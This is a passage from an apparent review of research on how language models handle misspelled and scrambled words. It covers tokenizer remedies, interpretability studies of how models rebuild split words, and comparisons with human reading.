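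Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions phrased as casual speech. Light training did not change how much accuracy the model lost when questions were phrased casually. Heavier training closed the gap, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the original questions from 60.9 to 58.0 per cent. They did not try this with typos.

Another approach is to keep the spelling correct and vary how the text is cut into tokens. Steger and colleagues trained models on text in which a token is picked at random and replaced with two shorter ones, and the process is repeated. The word "revolution" might be one token in one example and "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" in another. Random cuts reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with a billion parameters by 29.8 per cent on the letter puzzles when it had not had this training. After the training, accuracy hardly fell as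 the number of cuts increased, and it was no lower on text cut in the usual way.

The method needs no extra computation when people use the model, but it does require training. Steger and colleagues used 10,000 examples, each cut in ten different ways. Putting ten randomly cut examples in the prompt of a larger model helped less. When the test question was heavily re-cut, accuracy on the letter puzzles rose from 72.3 to as much as 80.7 per cent, but the gains on ordinary questions were modest. All these experiments used correctly spelled text, so they don't show whether a model that has learned that "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell "revolution" would also recognise "revoltuion".

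### Removing rare tokens

Byte-pair encoding leaves some tokens in the vocabulary that were useful only as steps towards longer ones. For example, once "assembly" has its own token, "sembly" seldom appears alone, so a model is trained on it very little. A typo can then make the tokenizer produce it. Sun and colleagues found that such tokens made up between 4 and 10 per cent of the Latin-letter tokens in six tokenizers.

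LiteToken removes leftover tokens. When the tokenizer produces one, LiteToken breaks it into smaller pieces, then joins the pieces again without using any of the removed tokens. For example, it changes "cor" and "ruptions" into "corruption" and "s". The model needs no further training.

To test LiteToken, Sun and colleagues put errors into 10,000 questions and scored how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones. The errors lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with LiteToken. LiteToken raised the score on the misspelled questions by only 0.50, from 79.66 to 80.16. The rest of the difference came from the correctly spelled questions, where the score fell by about 0.46. For Qwen3 32B, LiteToken raised the score by 0.18 on misspelled questions and lowered it by about 0.51 on correctly spelled ones.

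Sun and colleagues also chose errors that produced leftover tokens, so the test favoured their method. Many ordinary typos produce no leftovers, and LiteToken would do nothing about those.

### Bytes and pixels

A model can avoid the problem by not using learned tokens. ByT5's tokenizer has 259 tokens, nearly all of them bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each English letter takes one byte, so "problem" and "porblem" both become seven tokens and differ only in the order of two of them.

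In the comparison of 14 tokenizers, ByT5 lost the least accuracy to English spelling and grammar errors. But its loss from English noise was 14 per cent, close to the average of 15, so using bytes does not fully protect a model from typos. It also splits text into many more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, which amounted to 471 gigabytes of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer but only 100 gigabytes with ByT5's. Training a byte-level model on the same amount of text therefore requires nearly five times as many tokens.

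Pixel-based models receive text as a picture divided into small patches. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compares one of them, PIXEL, with BERT, an older Google model that uses ordinary tokens. At a noise level of 40 per cent, typos made BERT's input about 29 per cent longer, while PIXEL's became about 1 per cent shorter because some typos deleted letters. BERT lost 20.4 per cent of its original accuracy at judging whether a text was positive and 23.7 per cent at inference. PIXEL lost 3.5 and 7.2 per cent. Each loss is relative to the model's own score on correct text, so PIXEL's smaller losses do not by themselves show that it is more accurate than BERT on misspelled text.

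## How does a model recover the intended word?

A tokenizer may split "porblem" into four pieces that have little to do with "problem", yet a model often replies as if the word were spelled correctly. To find out where the model recovers the intended word, researchers examine the hidden states it computes while producing its reply, or alter those states and see how the reply changes.

### Joining the pieces of a word

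Rarer words reach a model in pieces even when they are spelled correctly, so it needs some way to join them. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for where this happens among the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the list of numbers that the model looks up for each token at the start. If the closest match was the list for "cats", they counted the word as retrieved.

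The retrieval rate began to rise after the fourth layer, peaked at more than 80 per cent around layer 15 and then declined, possibly because later layers prepare the prediction of the next token. The model retrieved 93 per cent of the words in at least one layer. With typos, such as "develpoment" or "develoment" for "development", the rate peaked around the same layer but at only 40 per cent, and the model retrieved 66 per cent of the words in at least one layer. A typo therefore seems to trigger the same process as a re-cut word, but with more failures. The test is strict, since a hidden state closer to "developing" than to "development" would count as a failure even though it kept most of the meaning.

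A language model that reads from left to right forms a representation of the whole word at the word's last piece, because it hasn't seen the whole word before then. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish real words from nonwords using the model's hidden state at a single piece. The classifier's accuracy reached 89 per cent with the last piece but only 61 per cent with the piece before it. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

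A word without its own token has no entry in the token list to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues tested such words by copying the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that instructed Llama 2 to repeat a word. If "unhappiness" were split into "un", "h" and "appiness", for instance, they would copy only the hidden state for "appiness". With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64 per cent of the time, so it can represent many words that its token list lacks. For 23 per cent of the words, it failed whichever layer the hidden state came from.

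Attention and the feed-forward networks seem to have different roles in recovering a word. In words of two tokens, the second token attends strongly to the first in the second and third layers, then largely ignores it. The feed-forward networks then add the word itself. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and switched off the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, about 5 per cent of the total. Retrieval fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while switching off the same number at random had little effect. The model also became worse at answering questions about the split words. When country names were split in two, it named the correct capital 88 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent with random outputs switched off and 41 per cent with the outputs that matched the country's name switched off.

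### Copying hidden states between runs

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this division of labour with activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, copies some of its internal values from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run continue. If the second run's result moves towards the first's, the copied values must carry information that distinguishes the inputs.

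Busigin and Pinter paired re-cut words that end in the same piece. Llama 2 7B joins "po" and "or" well, ending with a hidden state close to the one for "poor", but joins "err" and "or" badly. Since the last piece is the same, the difference has to come from what attention passes on from the piece before. Across thousands of such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output at the last piece from the well-joined word to the badly joined one closed 53 per cent of the gap. In the "error" run, for example, this would move the hidden state about halfway towards the one for "poor".

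Other pairs shared the first piece, as in "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". For these, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore passes on the identity of the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in 12 models. Longer words need more layers, and their middle pieces pass information along. Counting layers from zero, Llama 2 had most of the information it needed by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. This is earlier than the layers where Kaplan and colleagues could read the word, presumably because the information is present before it resembles the word's entry in the token list.

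The two teams disagree about how the feed-forward network works. Kaplan and colleagues think it acts as a store where the model looks the word up. Busigin and Pinter reject this because the result changed smoothly when they turned the network's output up or down. But they adjusted the output after the network had produced it, which could have a smooth effect even if the output came from a lookup. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the store as "soft", with several entries contributing to one word, so the two accounts may not differ much.

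A model's ability to join the pieces of a split word can depend on where the split falls. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible next words such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Typos also split words in odd places, but Busigin and Pinter tested only correct spellings.

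Yang and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which every character is a separate token. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the five closest matches for the hidden state of any character in the text. The table gives results for easy science questions.

| Model | Words recovered at the best layer | Accuracy with usual tokens | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
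| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 97% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 96% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 89% | 35.8 points |

Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. One reason may be that Llama's early layers recovered only about a quarter of the words, and most of the others appeared much later. When Yang and colleagues removed the recovered words from the hidden states from an early layer onwards, accuracy fell substantially in all three models, but it hardly changed when they started from a late layer. Words recovered late therefore seem to be of little use in answering the question. Timing doesn't explain how Qwen did so well with about half its words recovered, unless its hidden states hold the rest in a form that this test misses.

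### How much scrambling can a word survive?

None of these experiments varied how badly a word was misspelled. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, did this with internal scrambling. Their measure, SemRecScore, compares the hidden state of the original word's token, o, with the hidden state of the scrambled word's last token, s, at the same layer:

SemRecScore = (o · s) / (|o| × |s|)

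The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions count. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, and (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0. Wei and colleagues checked the score against the model's next-word predictions. When a word's final score was lower, the predictions usually differed more from those for the correct spelling.

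They then varied both the share of a word's inner letters that they scrambled, from none to all, and the share of surrounding words that they kept, replacing the rest with underscores. At a scrambling level of 0.5, for example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". With five levels of each, they tested 25 combinations on 7,556 samples from a reading-comprehension dataset, using three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

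In the first layer, a scrambled word's hidden state had little in common with the original's, even when the scrambling was light. The similarity score then rose through the layers. Wei and colleagues report near-perfect recovery when they scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, but a final score of only about 0.5 when they scrambled all of them. They also report that the second score was 30 per cent below the first, which would put the first at about 0.7 or 0.8, so "near-perfect" may be generous. Scrambling a quarter of the inner letters is also a very light change. In a ten-letter word, it affects two of the eight inner letters, so it amounts to a single swap.

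A score of 0.5 may represent much less than half the meaning. Busigin and Pinter used nearly the same measure on Llama 2 7B and found an average similarity of about 0.43 between hidden states for two different words that shared a piece. The models and layers differ, so the comparison is rough, but a fully scrambled word might be barely closer to its original than an unrelated word is.

In the largest model, the scores of badly scrambled words rose, then fell in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that a large model eventually treats such a word as a different word. The late layers may instead be mainly predicting what comes next, which after an unrecognised string may be another fragment of the string rather than the next word of the sentence.

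### Does context matter so little?

At each level of scrambling, scores were almost the same however much context was removed, dropping only slightly when every surrounding word was gone. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rebuild words mainly from word form and do not turn to context even when the letters are badly scrambled.

The experiment was unlikely to find a large effect. Llama models read from left to right, so masking the words after "relatinioshp" doesn't change its score, even if the model uses those words later. Only earlier words could change the score, and a word near the start of a passage has few of them.

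The choice of words also made context less necessary. Every word had at least ten letters and its own token, which means it was fairly common. Hardly any English word except "relationship" looks like "relatinioshp". Readers need context more for short misspellings such as "slat" for "salt", but the experiment didn't include any. It also didn't include the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits.

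Kaplan and colleagues also found that context made little difference. When they removed the 100 tokens they normally gave the model before each word, it retrieved slightly fewer words. Earlier context therefore probably adds little to the hidden state of a familiar word at the word's own position, but this result doesn't show how much context helps the model to answer. SemRecScore would not measure any help from later words, such as "swan" in "a youneg swan". A model can use such help without repairing the misspelled word, which may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues found that typos did less damage when the lost information appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

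### Typo neurons

If models have special machinery for typos, it should respond to misspelled words more than to correct ones. Tsuji and colleagues searched for such machinery in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, starting with neurons. They gave each neuron a score:

score = activity with typos − the larger of (activity with correct text, activity with re-cut text)

Suppose a neuron's average activity is 0.9 on text with typos, 0.2 on correct text, and 0.7 on correct text cut into as many pieces as the text with typos. Its score is 0.9 minus 0.7, or 0.2, because most of its response is to the cutting, not the wrong letters. Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5 per cent of neurons by this score typo neurons.

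All the models had many typo neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had more in the late ones. Tsuji and colleagues propose that neurons in the early and late layers use nearby tokens to repair typos, and that those in the middle layers use the wider context. They base this partly on an earlier theory about what each group of layers does, and they did not test it by changing the context.

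The researchers switched off the typo neurons and tested whether the models could still name a word from its definition. They had chosen definitions that each model could answer, so accuracy on the correctly spelled versions started at 100 per cent. The misspelled versions had one typo each.

| Model | Correct text, random neurons off | Correct text, typo neurons off | Typo, all neurons on | Typo, random neurons off | Typo, typo neurons off |
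|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91% | 73% | 69% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 85% |

Switching off typo neurons hurt performance more than switching off random ones in every model. In six of the ten models, it lowered performance by more percentage points on correct text than on misspelled text. The drop was larger on misspelled text only in three of the Qwen models. Neurons that only repaired typos would make no difference to correct text. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that typo neurons probably also process grammar or the structure of words.

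The name "typo neuron" may also mislead, because a neuron could respond strongly to typos either because it helps repair them or because they disrupt it. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. They compared definitions that Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo with ones it got wrong. In the successful cases, more of the typo neurons were between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the layers, so the neurons there are the best candidates for repairing typos. In the two larger Gemma models, the failures had more typo neurons in the early layers.

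### From the damaged word to the answer

A model can answer correctly without repairing every word, so it helps to trace the effect of damaged text on the answer. Garg and Beck (2026) did this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained small models, with attention but no feed-forward networks, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They also tested five existing language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science, commonsense and reading questions. They damaged the questions by deleting words, replacing them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambling their inner letters or adding irrelevant sentences. Scrambling inner letters did less harm than deleting or replacing words.

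Garg and Beck ran each model on damaged text and replaced ("patched") hidden states with those from the undamaged version, either at the damaged positions or at the others. In the first layer of a ten-layer number model, patching a damaged position changed the score of the right answer about 20 times as much as patching an undamaged one. Three or four layers later, the undamaged positions had the larger effect, and by the end nearly all the effect came from the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift, but at depths that varied with the task.

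Part of this shift is bound to happen. At the start, the hidden states at undamaged positions are the same in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. At the end, the model predicts from the last position alone. The informative part is how early copying the undamaged positions comes to have the larger effect. Garg and Beck call these effects signs of repair, but they measured only how much the answer's score changed. That measurement can't separate repair from harm, because harm from the damaged word would reach the answer by the same route as any repair.

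Patching also requires both versions to have the same number of tokens. Scrambling a word often changes that number, and Garg and Beck left out any prompt where it did. So their results on scrambled text may not hold for words that scrambling splits into many more tokens.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared how six kinds of change to a passage affect GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two small Qwen2.5 models. They altered 300 passages and compared each model's continuation with the one it wrote for the original passage, counting the edits needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the length of the longer one. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 model.

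| Change | Unit altered | 5% altered | 30% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard slips | Characters | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random words | Words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | Tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Synonyms | Words | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | Tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Typos look by far the most disruptive, but their rate counts characters, while the rate for random replacement counts words. Altering 5 per cent of characters damages about 23 per cent of five-letter words. This had about the same effect as replacing 30 per cent of words with random ones, so for this small model a misspelled word may be roughly as disruptive as a wrong one.

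Character changes and keyboard slips also altered GPT-2's hidden states the most, while shuffling tokens altered them much less. But typos change the number of tokens, so the comparison often matched hidden states from different parts of the text. Chan and colleagues note that this mixes the effect of the typo with the effect of the shifted positions.

They also found that the same changes can rank differently depending on the measure. At a rate of 30 per cent, random words and random tokens altered GPT-2's continuations equally, but random tokens made the text much harder for the model to predict. When the share of random characters rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the continuations changed more, yet each token became easier to predict, probably because badly damaged text breaks into single characters, and there are fewer characters than words to choose from.

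### Are there attention heads for typos?

Wei and colleagues think that certain attention heads respond to scrambling. For each scrambled word, they added up the attention from its last token to all of the word's tokens, including the last token itself. In certain heads, this total was high at every level of scrambling, and it rose as the scrambling got worse. But a badly scrambled word usually has more tokens, which adds more terms to the sum, so the total could rise even if no head responded to the scrambling. Wei and colleagues did not switch off any heads to test whether the models depend on them.

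Tsuji and colleagues switched off attention heads and got mixed results. They picked the heads whose attention changed most when a text had typos, which mostly meant that the attention spread more widely. In Qwen2.5 3B, switching off 1.5 per cent of heads chosen this way lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 92 to 41 per cent, while switching off random heads lowered it only to 88. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off the typo heads lowered accuracy from 95 to 67 per cent, but switching off random heads lowered it to 33. They ran each experiment only once, so their random choice for Gemma may have included an essential head. In the Llama models, accuracy fell below 20 per cent with either choice, so those results are weak evidence about typos.

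Garg and Beck found no sign of essential heads in their ten-layer number model. With 30 per cent of the numbers damaged, it predicted the next number correctly 67 per cent of the time. They then made all eight heads in a layer attend equally to every earlier position, one layer at a time, and accuracy averaged 65 per cent across the ten layers. That average could hide one layer that matters a great deal, and heads altered this way still pass on some information.

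In Llama 2 7B, however, Busigin and Pinter traced most of the attention effect in the second layer to three of its 32 heads. Patching those three closed 39 per cent of the gap, compared with 53 per cent for the whole layer's attention. The same patch had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat", so this attention matters mainly for joining pieces of a word.

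Some heads may specialise in joining the pieces of words, whether a typo or the tokenizer split them, which would be consistent with all these results. Such heads would attend strongly to scrambled words, as Wei and colleagues observed, and switching them off would also harm performance on correct text, as Tsuji and colleagues found. They would serve no purpose in Garg and Beck's number model, because each number is a single token. None of the four experiments shows a head that works only on typos.

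### Predicting failure

Garg and Beck also tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to predict failure before the model writes anything. They trained a simple classifier on the first layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Its AUC averaged 0.78 across models, tasks and kinds of damage. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Flagging the 10 per cent of prompts it rated riskiest would catch between 16 and 33 per cent of the failures, depending on the model.

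The classifier may partly be measuring how damaged the text is. Garg and Beck pooled prompts with 10 to 100 per cent damage, and heavier damage causes more failures. Another of their classifiers distinguished damaged prompts from undamaged ones almost perfectly after one layer. In the number models, they controlled for this by comparing only equally damaged sequences. The similarity between the damaged and undamaged hidden states then gave an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, but calculating it requires the undamaged text, which isn't available for a real user's message.

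Busigin and Pinter predicted from an early layer whether Llama 2 would join a word's pieces successfully, with an AUC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. They tested only the best and worst fifths of cases, which are the easiest to tell apart.

To see why some inputs fail, Garg and Beck moved a hidden state in steps from its undamaged value to its damaged one. At each step, they compared the actual change in the answer's score with a straight-line prediction from the starting point. The prediction was close near the start but got worse with distance. Its error was about twice as large for failures as for successes a quarter of the way along, and about four times as large at the end. Garg and Beck argue that failures lie in more sharply curved regions and have not simply moved further. But if simple curvature were the cause, both errors would grow with the square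 of the distance and their ratio would stay constant. The growing ratio suggests a more complicated response, and a larger move may still be part of the explanation.

### Training on damaged input

The number models were trained only on undamaged sequences, but they could still handle some damage. The ten-layer model predicted the next number correctly half the time when about 40 per cent of the numbers were wrong. Garg and Beck then trained it further on sequences in which they had replaced half the numbers with zeros. After that, it could predict the next number half the time with 90 per cent of the numbers damaged, and its accuracy on undamaged sequences fell only from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent. Training with heavier damage reduced that accuracy more, to 92 per cent when 70 per cent of the numbers were replaced and to 60 per cent when 90 per cent were.

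Number sequences suit this training unusually well. Each follows a simple rule, such as adding the same amount every time, and a few intact numbers can be enough to reveal it. Zeros are easy to spot, so a model can learn to ignore them. Sentences seldom repeat information so regularly, and a misspelled word often contains clues that a model should use.

When Garg and Beck trained Llama 3 8B on damaged questions, it generally became more robust, but no single level of damage was best for every task. Internal scrambling was among the kinds of damage the training helped with most. The gains were clearest on questions about a passage and smaller on science and commonsense questions, where the wording of the question was damaged but the answer options were intact.

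## Do people and models read scrambled words in the same way?

People and models both benefit from the fact that few English words turn into other words when their inner letters change places. There are exceptions, such as "form" and "from" or "salt" and "slat", but a word's first letter, last letter and inner letters in any order are usually enough to identify it.

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) tested how often different words become identical when their inner letters are put in alphabetical order, which turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng". They used the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of British speech and writing. Only 1,372 of its 1,094,782 distinct words, or about one in 800, ended up with the same spelling as another word. When they sorted all the letters, which also merges "listen" with "silent", the number rose to 13,904,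 or about one in 79.

Merging words are much more common in running text, because some of them are used very often. The 1,372 words occur about 2.5 million times in total, or one word in 40. With all letters sorted, 13,904 words merge, and they occur about 35.7 million times, which is more than a third of the corpus. Someone reading internally scrambled text would therefore meet an ambiguous word every two or three sentences, and someone reading fully scrambled text would meet several in most sentences. Full scrambling is worse partly because it also affects words of fewer than four letters, such as "who" and "how", which make up about 44 per cent of the corpus.

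### Choosing between merged words

Sperduti and Moreo then tested whether context is enough to tell merging words apart. In every sentence with a merging word, they replaced that word with a blank and checked whether BERT scored it higher than the words it merges with. In "I am originally ___ New York", for example, "from" had to score higher than "form". The right word scored higher 96.58 per cent of the time for words that merge under internal scrambling and 97.01 per cent for words that merge under full scrambling.

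A program that ignored the sentence and always picked the more common word might also score well, since common words dominate the test. Sperduti and Moreo did not report that baseline. But such a program would never pick "form" over "from" or "cloud" over "could", and BERT was right in more than 99 per cent of the sentences where "form" or "cloud" was the answer. It did badly on some rarer words, choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39.1 per cent of the time and "enquire" over "Enrique" 47.5 per cent. In some of its mistakes, the wrong word also made sense, as when it preferred "could" to "cloud" in a sentence about an "ash cloud" reaching a height of 15,000 metres.

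The rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, so BERT had better context than it would in a fully scrambled text. It could also use the words on both sides of the blank, whereas a left-to-right model has only the earlier ones at that point.

Sperduti and Moreo trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia to find out how much information is lost when sorting letters merges words. One learned from normal text, one from text with sorted inner letters, and one from text with all letters sorted. After equal training, they averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694 respectively on eight language tasks. With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the fully sorted one stayed at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that full sorting loses information that the first and last letters preserve. That is plausible, but the gap is small and each score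 appears to come from a single training run. They also didn't train the normal-text model for longer, and its lead might have widened again if they had.

These models did not learn to read scrambled words the way a person does. Alphabetical sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", and the tokenizer built for the sorted text had a single token for "pelope", so the models in effect learned English with a different but consistent spelling. They never had to recognise "poelpe" and "ploepe" as the same word, which is the difficult part of reading scrambled text.

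### Comparing the two readers

People and models show several similar patterns, but researchers have usually measured them with different tests.

| | People | Models | Obstacle to a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and inner letters | Transpositions at the beginning of a word slow reading most | Keeping the first letter in place helps more than keeping the last | People saw two letters moved, while models saw most of them moved |
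| Transposed and wrong letters | Wrong letters do much more harm | Wrong letters usually do more harm, but not in every maths test | The tests on models often changed numbers of letters or tokens as well |
| Sound | Readers use it to recognise words | Unclear | The tests on models did not separate sound from spelling |
| Word length | Longer words take longer to read | Words in more pieces need more layers | The main test of scrambling and hidden states used only long words |
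| Context | Helps, especially with ambiguous words | Helps, but may not change the hidden state of the misspelled word | Reading speed and hidden states measure different things |
| Main cost of errors | Time | Accuracy | People can usually slow down, while models have less control over how much computation they use |

The last difference is clear in an experiment reported in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty* (Hahn, Bisk and colleagues, 2019). Sixteen people read 20 newspaper articles in which either 10 or 50 per cent of the words contained errors. They answered 72 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, while people in an earlier experiment who had read the same articles without errors answered 70 per cent correctly. But when their eyes first reached a misspelled word, they looked at it for an average of 265 milliseconds, compared with 243 for a correct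 word.

People can look at a difficult word for longer, but a language model passes every token through the same number of layers. A misspelling usually adds tokens and therefore some computation, but the tokenizer determines how many. Models that write out their reasoning can spend more computation on a difficult word, although this has not always improved their answers. People also make errors when their time is limited, as the French readers did when they read misspelled sentences aloud. Part of the reason people slow down while models make errors is therefore that people are allowed to take as long as they like.

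The first letter may also be important for different reasons in people and models. Cao and colleagues describe their models' reliance on first and last letters as consistent with human reading. People see the outer letters of a word more clearly, an advantage that a model reading tokens does not have. The model may instead have learned that the beginning of a word helps predict the rest, which could be one reason people rely on it too.

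Hahn and colleagues also compared transpositions such as "innocetn" with misspellings that people had made, such as "inocent". Readers looked at slightly more of the words in texts with transpositions. The difference in how long they first looked at a word was about 1 millisecond, which could be chance. In Zhao and colleagues' test, real misspellings lowered a model's performance more than simulated keyboard slips did, but the two sets of errors were not matched closely enough to establish a difference between people and models.

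Sound could explain why people cope well with real misspellings. Larson (2005), in *The Science of Word Recognition*, cites evidence that people recognise regularly pronounced words like "mint" and "hint" faster than exceptions like "pint". Phonetic errors made up 36 per cent of the misspellings that Hahn and colleagues used. But the misspellings were also more familiar than the transpositions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sound from that of familiarity. A text model has no audio input, but it could learn from rhymes, dictionaries and common misspellings that "fone" means "phone". To test whether it uses this information, an experimenter could compare "problum" with an equally rare misspelling that sounds less like "problem".

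### Do people adapt while models do not?

Wei and colleagues propose that people rely on word form at first and turn to context when the letters are not enough, while models rely on word form however badly the word is damaged. They did not test any people, so their claim about people depends on earlier research.

Wei and colleagues cite Larson for the idea that people recognise words mainly by their overall shape, but Larson concludes the opposite: "Word shape is no longer a viable model of word recognition." In one experiment that Larson reviews, people looked for misspellings of words like "than". When the wrong letter looked like the h it replaced, they missed 15 per cent of errors that kept the word's outline ("tban") and 19 per cent of errors that changed it ("tnan"). When the wrong letter looked less like an h, they missed only 8 per cent of errors that kept the outline ("tdan") and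 10 per cent of those that changed it ("tman"). Errors were harder to notice when the wrong letter resembled the right one, but not when the word kept its outline.

Wei and colleagues also cite Rayner and colleagues for the claim that the prefrontal cortex helps readers infer badly scrambled words from context. But the Durham experiment measured eye movements and reading speed, not brain activity.

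Pelli and Tillman (2007), in *Parts, Wholes, and Context in Reading*, tested more directly whether people adapt. They showed 11 people passages from a murder mystery, one word at a time, and found the fastest rate at which each person could still read 80 per cent of the words correctly. They removed context by shuffling the order of the words, and damaged the letters by replacing them with others that look similar in peripheral vision.

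| Letters | Words in order | Words shuffled | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 401 words per minute | 291 | 110 |
| Replaced with similar ones | 135 words per minute | 93 | 42 |

The gain from context, in words per minute, was smaller with wrong letters (the second row) than with correct ones, although it was similar as a proportion, at 45 per cent and 38 per cent. It should have been larger with wrong letters if people relied more on context when the letters were damaged. Pelli and Tillman also removed word shape by alternating capitals and small letters. Across all the combinations, they could predict reading speed fairly well by adding a fixed amount for each source of information. On average, letters contributed 62 per cent of the total, context 22 and word shape 16.

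The share for word shape may be too high. Larson describes an experiment in which alternating capitals disrupted made-up words as much as real ones, even though nobody remembers the shape of a made-up word. Pelli and Tillman's method also prevented people from going back to an earlier word, which is one way they could use context when letters are unclear. The method used wrong letters, so it doesn't show how context helps when the letters are correct but out of order.

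Some evidence suggests that context changes how people handle letter order. *Semantic predictability eliminates the transposed-letter effect* (2012) found that the usual difference between transposed and wrong letters disappeared when the sentence made a word highly predictable. This shows stronger context affecting how people use letters, whereas Wei and colleagues claim that damaged letters make people use context more.

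A reader can also appear to adapt without changing strategy. Suppose a sentence makes "salt" nine times as likely as "slat". If the letters fit both words equally well, context raises the probability of "salt" from 50 to 90 per cent. If the letters favour "salt" by 1,000 to 1, the same context raises it only from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The reader multiplies the odds by nine in both cases, as in the Bayesian Reader, but context makes a noticeable difference only when the letters are ambiguous. An experimenter who counted only correct answers might conclude that the reader had switched to relying on context.

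The evidence that models do not adapt is also weak, so neither side of the contrast between people and models is well established. SemRecScore does not measure any help from later words, and BERT's success at filling in blanks shows that at least one model can choose a word from context without seeing any of its letters.

### Surprise, one letter at a time

A more promising way to compare people with models is to see whether a model's predictions match people's reading times. Hahn and colleagues did this with surprisal, which measures how unexpected something is. A letter that a model considers certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. The surprisal of a word is the sum over its letters:

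surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(letter | everything before it)

"Innocetn" should have high surprisal because n rarely follows t in English. "Inocent" should be less surprising, since all its letter combinations are common. Errors earlier in the text should also raise the surprisal of a correct word, because they make it harder to predict what comes next.

To test these predictions, Hahn and colleagues trained a model on newspaper articles one character at a time, without a tokenizer that groups letters. They then measured the surprisal of every word their participants had read. Misspelled words were more surprising than correct ones, transpositions were more surprising than real misspellings, and all words were more surprising when the text had more errors. People's eye movements showed the same three patterns. The model's surprisal on the text with errors also predicted reading times better than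 its surprisal on the corrected text, so the errors contributed to the match.

A similar model that worked with whole words predicted that people would find misspelled words easier to read than correct ones, the reverse of the actual effect. Its vocabulary contained only the 10,000 most common words, and it treated every other word, including misspellings, as the same unknown item. About 17 per cent of the words in the correctly spelled articles were outside this vocabulary, so the model gave the unknown item a fairly high probability.

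The overall error rate also had a smaller relative effect on the character model than on people. When errors rose from 10 to 50 per cent of words, people looked at each word for about 7 milliseconds longer, whether or not it was misspelled. That is about 30 per cent of the 24 milliseconds that an error added to the word containing it. In the model, the equivalent figure was only 11 per cent. People may become more cautious when they notice many mistakes in a text, and a measure of surprise alone would not capture this.

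Modern language models usually predict tokens, so their surprisal may behave differently. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined this in Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. Real words were easiest for the models to predict, made-up words that follow English spelling rules were harder, and strings that break the rules were hardest. This resembles the difference Hahn and colleagues proposed between "inocent" and "innocetn". But the gap between real words and rule-breaking strings was already large before training, so much of it must have come from the tokenizer. When the researchers controlled for the number of tokens, the gap grew during training, which suggests that the models gradually learned which letter sequences are normal.

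### Networks that see words as pictures

Researchers can also give a network the same visual information as a person. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account*, Yin, Biscione and Bowers (2023) trained 11 image networks to recognise pictures of 1,000 words. They compared the networks with masked-priming data from more than 900 people, covering 28 ways to alter a six-letter word.

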